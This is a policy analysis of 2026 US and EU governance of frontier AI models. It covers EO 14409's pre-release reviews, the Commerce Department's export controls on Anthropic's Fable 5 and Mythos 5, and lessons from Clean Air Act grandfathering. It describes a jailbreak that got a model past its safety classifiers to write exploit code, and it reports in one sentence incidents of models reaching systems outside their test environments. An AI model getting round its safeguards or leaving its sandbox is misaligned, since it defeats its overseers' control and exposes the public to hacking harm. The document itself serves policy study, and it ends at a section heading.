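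Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, for the conservative news site the Daily Signal, that defenders of the secrecy cited national security and the fact that officials were still revising the document. Neil Chilson, Koopman's colleague at the Abundance Institute, accepted that the government might need to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. He argued that the framework was a final agency decision and so a public record, and that executive privilege, which protects some of the president's communications, did not extend to the agencies involved.

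Secrecy may also reduce participation, because companies need to know what they would be volunteering for. People in the industry told Semafor that firms left out of the briefing might stay out of the reviews as a result. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition from left and right was calling for publication, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The largest laboratories had read and commented on a draft of the rules, while smaller competitors had to guess what the rules said. The White House had not published the text by 10 September, when CBS News asked about it, or by 13 October, when Conner listed the questions it left open.

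### The exclusion of open-weight models

Section 3 of the order refers to "AI models" in general, so the exclusion of open-weight models came from the officials who wrote the framework. They also specified that nothing in the framework restricts an open model after its release. The exclusion may not last. According to Mitchell, officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models.

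The administration has commercial reasons for leaving out open-weight models. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whom the NSA Director must consult about the threshold, wants the rest of the world to adopt American open-source AI. Nvidia, a leading US developer of open-weight models, sent staff to the August meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had seen Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before. The timing suggests Nvidia had a chance to make its case, but it doesn't prove that Huang obtained the exclusion.

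The exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so a warning could keep them off other people's computers only if it came in the weeks before release. The exclusion does less damage while the most capable models are closed, but it would do more if an American company published the weights of a model as capable as Mythos.

Even if the framework included open-weight models, it would still not cover Chinese ones. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. Another of Axios' sources said American companies cooperate partly to stay in the government's good graces. Chinese companies have no such motive.

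### Models that the government has examined

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first model to go through something like the order's process. In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model's release to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI complied and began a limited preview on 26 June. Fortune (2026) reported that the company linked the step to EO 14409 but acknowledged that the order's framework did not exist yet.

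OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in the new family, below "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its internal safety rules. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. Officials were evidently willing to intervene at a lower level of ability than the one that triggers OpenAI's strictest safeguards. It is unknown whether the NSA's threshold is also lower, since officials may not have finished their benchmark by then.

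The request was also firmer than the word "request" suggests. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned the company not to go ahead without approval from more agencies. Altman wrote in a memo that this was not OpenAI's "preferred long term model". The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told CNBC the next day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but he did not describe them.

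GPT-6 Astra came after the framework was complete. In an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model. He said the process was voluntary, but "we of course did it." OpenAI describes Astra as much more dangerous than GPT-5.6. Its *Safety overview* rates Astra Critical because, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

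Even so, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the government requested no changes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). OpenAI had blocked the most advanced cyber abilities in both versions planned for release, which may be why officials were satisfied. The Next Web is more skeptical, arguing that the absence of objections does not mean anyone cleared the model, since the order offers no approval.

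The Critical rating is OpenAI's own, and neither Altman nor Brockman is reported as saying that the NSA had designated Astra a covered frontier model. The review makes a designation likely, because the order offers the access period only for covered models. However, a developer can also submit a model to find out whether it qualifies, and the answer need not become public. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, did not name the participating companies when he discussed the program on 27 August. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes him as saying "We want access to all the models", which goes beyond the order's category of covered models.

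### Is it a licensing system?

A license is permission that a company must obtain before it acts. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes one, and the administration has consistently called the framework voluntary. Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government has created a licensing system anyway. He set out his reasoning in August in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and repeated the charge in the title of an October article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

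Conner bases his argument on the sequence of events. On 2 June the president signed an order that disclaimed any preclearance. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied the export controls that took Anthropic's models away from the public. Two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for approval before releasing it broadly. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Other developers saw what happened to Anthropic, and he calls the use of export controls an "implicit threat" to them all.

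Some critics on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted on the day of the limited GPT-5.6 launch, called the program a de facto preapproval regime and noted that its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden had.

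The legal case against Conner's description is strong. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the order could not have created a mandatory system even without its disclaimer, because it cites no statute that would allow one. It adds that courts would quickly block an agency that tried to impose one. The Anthropic episode is also weaker evidence about the framework than Conner suggests. Officials had not yet written the framework on 12 June, so the export controls cannot have been a penalty for refusing to join it.

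But Conner's claim is about what companies can refuse in practice, and the GPT-5.6 case supports it. OpenAI had planned an open launch. It changed the plan at the government's request, made what Altman called "many changes" during the talks, and released the models widely only after officials agreed. Astra's review looks more like the process in the order, since OpenAI reported no demands. OpenAI cooperated in both cases. A better test would be whether a leading developer could decline a review and release its model on schedule without consequences.

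The informality can leave a developer worse off than a licensing system would. A company that is refused a license usually gets a written decision and can appeal. Under Section 5(c) of EO 14409, a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer can't sue under the order to challenge a designation or a long delay. Conner worries about favoritism for this reason. Officials could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor's go ahead or, in his example, give the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee early access before an election.

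Conner allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he proposes that Congress let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and the possibility of a congressional override. NYU Stern's center views the order more favorably but also sees it as a possible basis for legislation. The center believes a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark that can detect when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and that such a benchmark is a sturdier foundation than Biden's order provided.

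The most recent reporting goes further than Conner's August article. On 6 December, VandeHei wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime but approved of the cooperation behind it. Officials had also asked the leading laboratories to pause mathematical work that might help break encryption, a request about research rather than the release of a model. If the government has rejected models, section 3(c) describes the system poorly. But VandeHei does not name the models or mention EO 14409, and officials may have relied on the framework, on some other power or on persuasion alone.

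## Why aim at future models rather than those already in use?

The main argument for aiming at future models is that a government has the most options before a developer releases a model. It can ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or a delay without taking away a product that customers already use. Supporters also point to how little anyone knows about the next model, to fairness toward developers and their customers, and to politics. Critics answer that models in use do harm today and can become more capable over time. They can also cite the existing coal plants that Congress exempted from new pollution rules in the 1970s, which ran for decades longer than it expected.

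### Acting before release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) set out the argument for aiming at future models three months before Biden signed EO 14110. A developer may fail to predict or detect a frontier model's dangerous abilities before releasing it. Models spread quickly, and those abilities could soon reach criminals or hostile governments, whom no regulator controls. Safeguards on a released model are only partly effective, because users keep finding ways around them. A rule that takes effect after release may therefore come too late.

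The benefit of acting early depends on how a model is released. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, stress that officials may have no way to fix a mistake once an open-weight model is out, partly because attackers can remove its safeguards. For hosted models, which a developer can still change or withdraw, the main benefit is that defenders get more time to prepare. Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, for example, used a private version of Mythos to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers could exploit them.

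Leicht and Phillips-Robins, both fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, think a few weeks may have been enough in that case. They don't expect a few weeks to be enough for biological weapons, because vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and disease surveillance take much longer to prepare. The 30 days in EO 14409 therefore suit hacking threats better than biological ones. The argument from irreversibility is strongest for open-weight models, which the August 2026 framework leaves out.

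Some officials wanted to go further. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for FDA-style approval of models before release. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that such licensing could stifle innovation. They add that some of the most serious risks may come from models that companies use internally and never release. The 2023 reporting requirement would have covered such a model if its training used enough compute, but the access period in EO 14409 does not.

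### What nobody knows about the next model

After a model has been on the market for a year, millions of people have tried it, researchers have published its flaws, and the developer has records of how customers misuse it. Nobody has this evidence for a model still in training. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that people expect frontier models to have abilities that are hard to predict before development and may not be obvious even afterward. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, says that each new generation "resets the questions" about how to advance and protect these systems.

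Mythos made this argument more concrete. The investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, have dismissed most warnings about future models as hypothetical. But Sacks conceded that the cyber risks of Mythos were "more on the real side", according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins.

The next dangerous model may also come from a different company. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that in June 2026 the models best at hacking belonged to a few companies that had agreed to restrict them, but that other developers would catch up and some would not restrict theirs. The law firm describes EO 14409 as an attempt to "get ahead of that curve". Early access gives the government a preview of abilities that will later be common, even if the developers who spread them never join the framework.

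A record of use is only limited evidence that a model is safe, however. Users can miss the same abilities that a developer missed during testing. The absence of a known disaster may mean that the model is harmless, that few skilled attackers have tried it, or that those who succeeded kept quiet. Limited testing staff should probably still start with new models, which have no record of use, but this doesn't justify never testing old ones.

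### Notice, reliance and political opposition

A developer that knows about a rule before training can budget for red-team tests, secure the servers that will hold the weights and keep records of its training data. Such planning is easiest under a compute threshold and much harder under EO 14409, because a developer can't design for a classified test.

Complying later can also cost more. Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, and the attorney Jack Lienke discuss this for power plants in The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (2016). An engineer can design a new plant around its pollution controls, while an old plant may need an expensive retrofit. The comparison works for some AI rules, such as those that require training records, which a company can't easily reconstruct if it never kept them. But a company can run a hacking test on a two-year-old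 model as easily as on a new one.

Businesses also build products on the models they rent, and those products may stop working if the model becomes unavailable. Anthropic's customers faced this in June 2026, when export controls led to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A month later, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave companies with generative AI systems already on sale four extra months to start marking output as AI-made, so that they could adapt "without disrupting the market".

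Hsu (2006), in *What's Old Is New*, recalls an older argument from fairness, that democratic governments do not change the rules in the middle of the game. Revesz and Lienke reply that laws change often, usually in ways investors can foresee. Society doesn't compensate investors when demand falls or a better technology arrives, and shielding them from new laws may encourage them to overinvest in harmful activities that the law does not yet cover. Customers' reliance on a model is a better argument against withdrawing it, but a weak one against requiring the developer to report test results while the model stays on the market.

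The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains that exempting existing equipment limits political opposition to a rule by lowering its visible cost. Revesz and Lienke describe how the exemption can also split an industry, because established companies that have finished growing may welcome a rule whose costs fall on newcomers.

That split is less likely in AI, where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell the leading current models and are also training the next ones. Rules for future models have met plenty of opposition. Legislators repeatedly amended California's SB 1047, which had the same threshold as EO 14110, after critics said it would stifle innovation, and the governor vetoed it. According to Arnold & Porter, Trump withdrew the May 2026 draft of his order after reportedly raising concerns that it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors. A high threshold probably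 reduces opposition more by leaving out small developers than by leaving out old models.

### Harm from models in use

Sexton's memo expands on Cohere's complaint that thresholds can distract governments from immediate risks. People already use AI for scams, discrimination, deepfakes and sexual images made without consent. Much of this can be done with models far less capable than a frontier model, so a rule for the next frontier model will not stop it. Sexton also points to agents such as OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw, which connect a model to a computer and let it carry out tasks. Rules written for models don't cover the agent software, and the model it uses may be old.

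Other laws can deal with some of these harms. Sexton cites the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to distribute intimate images without consent. It punishes the person responsible, whatever tool they used, but this works less well when that person is anonymous or abroad. Sexton also supports rules for frontier models but objects to relying on them alone.

The EU does both. Its 2026 amendments banned AI systems that generate such images, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026, including to systems already on sale. Makers of older products get extra time to meet some design and labeling rules, but no extra time to stop a practice that lawmakers consider abusive.

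### How an old model gains new abilities

A model's weights can stay the same for years while people find ways to do more with it. They can give it tools, such as software that lets it run a program, read the error message and try again. They can also use more inference compute, for instance by having the model attempt the same task many times. Suppose a model finds a working exploit in 2% of its attempts and a program can check each result. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Real attempts tend to fail for similar reasons, so the gain is usually smaller, but it doesn't require retraining the model.

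Further training changes a model's weights and can cost far less than the original training run. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) surveys ways to change the behavior and abilities of models that companies may already have deployed, and notes that regulators may need developers to document these changes.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), published within two months of EO 14110, argues that government oversight of large training runs would miss cheap improvements made afterward. The paper recommends testing models with the best enhancements available at the time and leaving a safety margin, so that a model stays below a dangerous level of capability even when someone improves it further. It also calls for rules on enhancements and on how developers deploy models.

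Testing before release with a generous margin would deal with part of the problem, but testers can't try a technique that nobody has invented. Several proposals therefore add later checks. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposed a scheme, modeled on the approval of drugs and aircraft, in which developers would repeat a sample of the tests on a deployed model after significant changes, including new techniques for using it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested repeating risk assessments at regular intervals, such as every three months. *Frontier AI Regulation* argues for acting early but concludes that regulators should be involved throughout a model's life, including when someone enhances it after release.

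Supporters of a narrower rule can reply that new tools usually improve new models too, so an old model rarely catches up. This reduces the risk somewhat in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the newer model to find flaws first. It helps less with biological weapons, because if an old model becomes able to guide a non-expert through making one, a better model elsewhere does little to reduce the danger.

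### What happened to the old coal plants

The best evidence on exempting existing products comes from the US Clean Air Act. In 1970 Congress limited pollution from new industrial plants but left most existing ones without comparable federal limits. In 1977 it added New Source Review, a demanding permit process that in practice forced new coal plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from exhaust gas. Old plants didn't need this permit unless their owners substantially modified them.

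The exemption gave owners a reason to keep old plants. Suppose a new plant would cost $500 million to build and save $550 million in running costs over its life, making it worth building. If the law requires a $100 million scrubber only on the new plant, the total rises to $600 million, and keeping the old plant becomes cheaper. The rule meant to clean up the industry then keeps its dirtiest equipment running, which economists call the "old plant effect".

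Congress had expected old coal plants to close on their own. In the 1970s people thought a coal plant would last about 30 years, and Senator Howard Baker predicted that most of the 200 plants then over 20 years old would close within five to 20 years. But *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) found that more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018. In 2012 almost a fifth of the country's coal capacity was more than 50 years old, according to The Regulatory Review.

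Age alone doesn't prove that the exemption was responsible, since owners may have underestimated how long boilers last. Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025), in *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler*, the published version of that study, used data on state pollution rules to help isolate the effect of the federal rule. The exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a drop from roughly 4% to 1.6%. Exempt boilers also ran about 1,150 more hours a year, or 48 days of continuous operation. The team estimated that the additional sulfur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion in damage a year. This estimate is less secure than the finding on retirement, because the 2022 draft had given up to $65 billion for 1998 alone.

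The exemption also gave owners of old plants a reason to defend it. Revesz and Lienke argue that Congress had only postponed the industry's opposition, as these owners lobbied to keep and extend their advantage. Hsu calls grandfathering an "invitation to rent-seeking", in which companies work to win legal privileges instead of making better products. The Justice Department was still suing companies over New Source Review almost thirty years after the 1977 amendments.

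Even these critics would have given old plants some relief. Revesz and Lienke would have preferred an exemption that ended when a plant turned 30, or the approach of the Clean Water Act of 1972. That law gave existing facilities five years to meet a fairly lax standard and another six to meet one almost as strict as that for new facilities. It eliminated most water pollution from pipes and other identifiable sources and shows that Congress could pass a major environmental law without a lasting exemption.

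### How AI models differ from power plants

A developer that held back a new model to avoid a reporting rule would soon lose customers, because a new model can do work that its predecessor could not. A new power plant, by contrast, sells the same electricity as an old one, only more cheaply. Sexton's list of frontier models in May 2026 included GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April. By early September, OpenAI had released two successors.

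The rules have also been cheap compared with training. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its proposed reports to take 5,000 hours a year. At an assumed $200 an hour, that would cost $1 million, about 1% of Clark's estimate for a single training run at the threshold. By contrast, a scrubber for a medium-sized boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million, according to federal estimates that Bialek and colleagues cite. The main burden of EO 14409 on developers is time. A month matters in such a fast-moving market, but the government can use a model while the developer finishes its own preparations.

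On this evidence, neither order gave a developer much reason to delay replacing a model, but a stricter rule might. If new models needed a license that took more than 16 months to get, as permits for new coal boilers did on average between 2002 and 2014, a developer would have good reason to keep improving a model that didn't need one.

If rules cover only new models, a developer might avoid them by not calling its model "new". Developers constantly retrain and repackage their models, and *AI Model Registries* (2024) acknowledges that the line between one model and the next can be unclear. The paper suggests registering similar models as a family. It also notes that a developer could weaken the security around an older model, or offer new ways to use it, years after release, without creating what counts as a new model. The Clean Air Act had a similar weakness, because a plant's exemption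 depended on whether its owner had modified it enough for the rules for new plants to apply.

Open-weight models are the other exception to fast replacement. A company can shut down a hosted model when it becomes unprofitable, but people can keep running downloaded copies for as long as they want. These copies don't wear out or become more expensive to maintain, and better tools may make them more useful over time.

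### The EU's deadline for existing models

The EU's AI Act temporarily exempts older general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, companies that put a model on the market after 2 August 2025 had to comply from the start, while companies whose models were already on the market have until 2 August 2027. Most models are subject to documentation and copyright duties, and the most advanced are also subject to safety duties.

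The amendments of July 2026 did not change that deadline. They postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which are defined by their use and include systems that identify people by their bodies or faces. They also rewrote the second paragraph of Article 111, which covers older high-risk systems, and added a fourth on marking AI-made content. The third paragraph, on general-purpose models, stayed the same. *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended article, with the date still set at 2 August 2027.

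| What was already on the market | Treatment after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models from before 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 (unchanged) |
| Systems generating text, images, audio or video from before 2 August 2026 | Had to start marking their output by 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems from before the rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Exempt until their design changes significantly |
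| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

The exemption for high-risk systems looks much more like the Clean Air Act than the one for general-purpose models does. According to the European Union's explanation of the change, a company that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling others of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. That gives companies a reason to rush a product out before the deadline and then avoid improving it. The Clean Air Act was stricter on this point, because a new coal plant had to meet the new rules even if it was built to an old design.

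For general-purpose models, the fixed end date removes most of that incentive. Two years is also long enough for many hosted models to go out of use before the deadline. Companies that keep an older model on the market will have to document it. They can leave out information about training data that is unavailable or disproportionately hard to provide, if they disclose and justify the gap, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025).

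If another company modifies an old model during the grace period using more than a third of its original training compute, the Commission treats the result as a new model, and that company must comply immediately. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. The one-third figure is only indicative, and changes that fall below it can still make a model more capable. Better tools and more attempts per task use no training compute, and a short round of further training uses far less than a third.

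### Practice in enforcing a rule

Officials learn to enforce a rule by applying it, but if a threshold is above every existing model, they may have no cases until the first dangerous one arrives. Leicht and Phillips-Robins don't object to prospective rules, but their warning that governments can't create standards and test procedures "at the eleventh hour" applies here. In July 2026, the two judged that neither the US government nor outside evaluators were ready to test models before release on a large scale. Without that capacity, they expect officials to either ban the next alarming model or do nothing.

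Officials can still prepare under a rule aimed at future models. The Commerce Department got some practice collecting reports through its January 2024 survey, when almost no model in use exceeded the threshold. Testers can also practice on released models, as NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI allowed.

The EU's schedule began with a practice year, when companies with new models had legal duties but the European Commission could not yet fine them. It expected these companies to work informally with the technical staff of its AI Office. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, so officials will have used them for a year when the same rules start to apply to older models.

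## What has the government done about models already released?

Under EO 14409, the government asks developers for access to models before release. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two models that Anthropic had already released. The department's export control authority is independent of the order, and it had published no threshold from which Anthropic could have predicted the action.

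Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend software and networks.

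### The directive of 12 June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

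Lutnick cited national security but did not describe the danger. The reason came out over the following days. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, had found a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts the government's account, given by David Sacks, with Anthropic's. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic called it narrow and said the government had offered only verbal evidence. In the company's own tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried on the exploit,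 including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has published nothing to contradict it. Officials could still have had reason for concern, because only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using an exceptionally good hacking model. A small gap in them might have led to a larger one, although the Amazon researchers had not shown that it did.

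### Is access to a model an export?

Bloomberg obtained Lutnick's letter and published it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security can use to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that a new regulation normally needs. Just Security explains that Commerce had fairly regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, writes that the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

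Lutnick cited two provisions. The first concerns exports that would serve military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but his letter covered foreigners of every nationality and did not identify any such use. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

Neither provision establishes that someone who asks a model a question and reads the answer has received an export. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a user of Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. The Bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

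Commerce could respond that a model's answers reveal the technology, because a rival can collect huge numbers of them and train its own model on them, a practice known as distillation. Harvard Law Review compares the answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can, with considerable work, recover source code from object code, yet the rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

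Rozenshtein finds the legal basis more plausible. He suggests that answers useful for building cyberattack tools might count as controlled technology, although Lutnick's letter restricted the models and not particular kinds of answer. But he doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export. In January the House had passed a bill extending export controls to foreigners' remote access to controlled technology, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law clearly covered it. Controls on the weights have a stronger legal basis, but they would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers who could fix the problem.

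The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. Commerce dropped the license requirement a week later, so the next developer to receive such a letter may face the same uncertainty.

### The objections

Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief now at the AI security startup Corridor, organized an open letter to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. According to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, the signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They said the jailbreak had only unlocked secure code review, which defenders do every day. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June.

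Stamos also objected to the lack of a written standard. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, he said that when a regulator grounds a Boeing aircraft, the company knows the aviation rules, the reason for the grounding and what would get the plane flying again. Anthropic, he said, knew none of these things about its own case. He also said that Anthropic had "permission" to release Fable 5, which overstates the government's role, since no law required permission. But Anthropic did say that the US government had helped red-team the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the government still acted three days after the release.

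Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the requirement. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation and notice process that the 2018 act requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology.

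Some critics suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had already stopped working with Anthropic, and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Stamos thought officials might have overreacted to something they did not fully understand, or might have been punishing a company out of favor. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests that they were worried about more than one company, though only Anthropic received a legal order.

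Anthropic argued that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute, but that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product. It said that treating such a jailbreak as grounds for recall across the industry would essentially stop new releases of frontier models.

### How access returned

Commerce lifted the license requirement in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to approved organizations without a license, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the requirement, he ended it for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

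The terms are only partly public. In the first letter, Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic then published four commitments:

- to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
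- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work toward a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic said these promises expanded its existing work with the government, and it isn't known whether Commerce demanded any of them in return for lifting the control. The first mostly concerns models Anthropic had not yet released, so a dispute over a model already on the market ended partly with promises about later models.

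The change to Fable 5 itself was small. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It reported no change to the underlying model. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that finding is right, the fix did little to limit what a user could learn about these particular flaws. It may be more useful against later variations on the technique that might otherwise bring out stronger abilities.

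Anthropic acknowledged that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first point. Under such a standard, officials might have scored the technique differently, but they would have had to explain their reasons.

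### Acting before and after release

Section 3(c) of EO 14409 disclaims licensing, but Lutnick imposed a license requirement under a different law. An order for new models therefore doesn't protect older ones from powers Congress has already granted. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects companies' willingness to comply with the voluntary order.

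OpenAI's GPT-5.6 makes a useful comparison, because the government intervened over both companies' models in the same month and for similar reasons.

| | GPT-5.6 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before release | Three days after release |
| Means | A request | A license requirement |
| Effect on the public | A later launch | Loss of a model already in use |
| Broad access | Cleared on 8 July | Restored on 1 July |
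| Published threshold | None | None |

Anthropic disabled both models within hours, which weakens the claim that rules for hosted models come too late once people are using them. The government also had a specific finding to act on, which testing before the launch had not produced. However, withdrawing the models could not take back the answers users had already collected.

It was also more disruptive. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Stamos thought the damage was limited because few businesses had yet built the model into important systems, but he predicted widespread outages if the same thing happened to Opus 4.8. He also cited a warning from the security engineer Niels Provos that companies would now want an open-weight model as a backup because they could no longer depend on American providers. If many companies do this, the government will have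 less control over the models they use.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a short safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Greg Brockman (OpenAI) and Elon Musk (xAI). The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached systems outside their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

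Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and problems get fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs.

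The accord extends to models already in use. Its text, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), calls on companies to monitor "their models during training and deployment". That passage has no cutoff date or threshold, so read literally, it covers even a two-year-old model that a company still offers.

However, the accord creates no regulatory requirements, and nobody can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories accepted that laws might follow. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

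### Commitments by companies and rules for models

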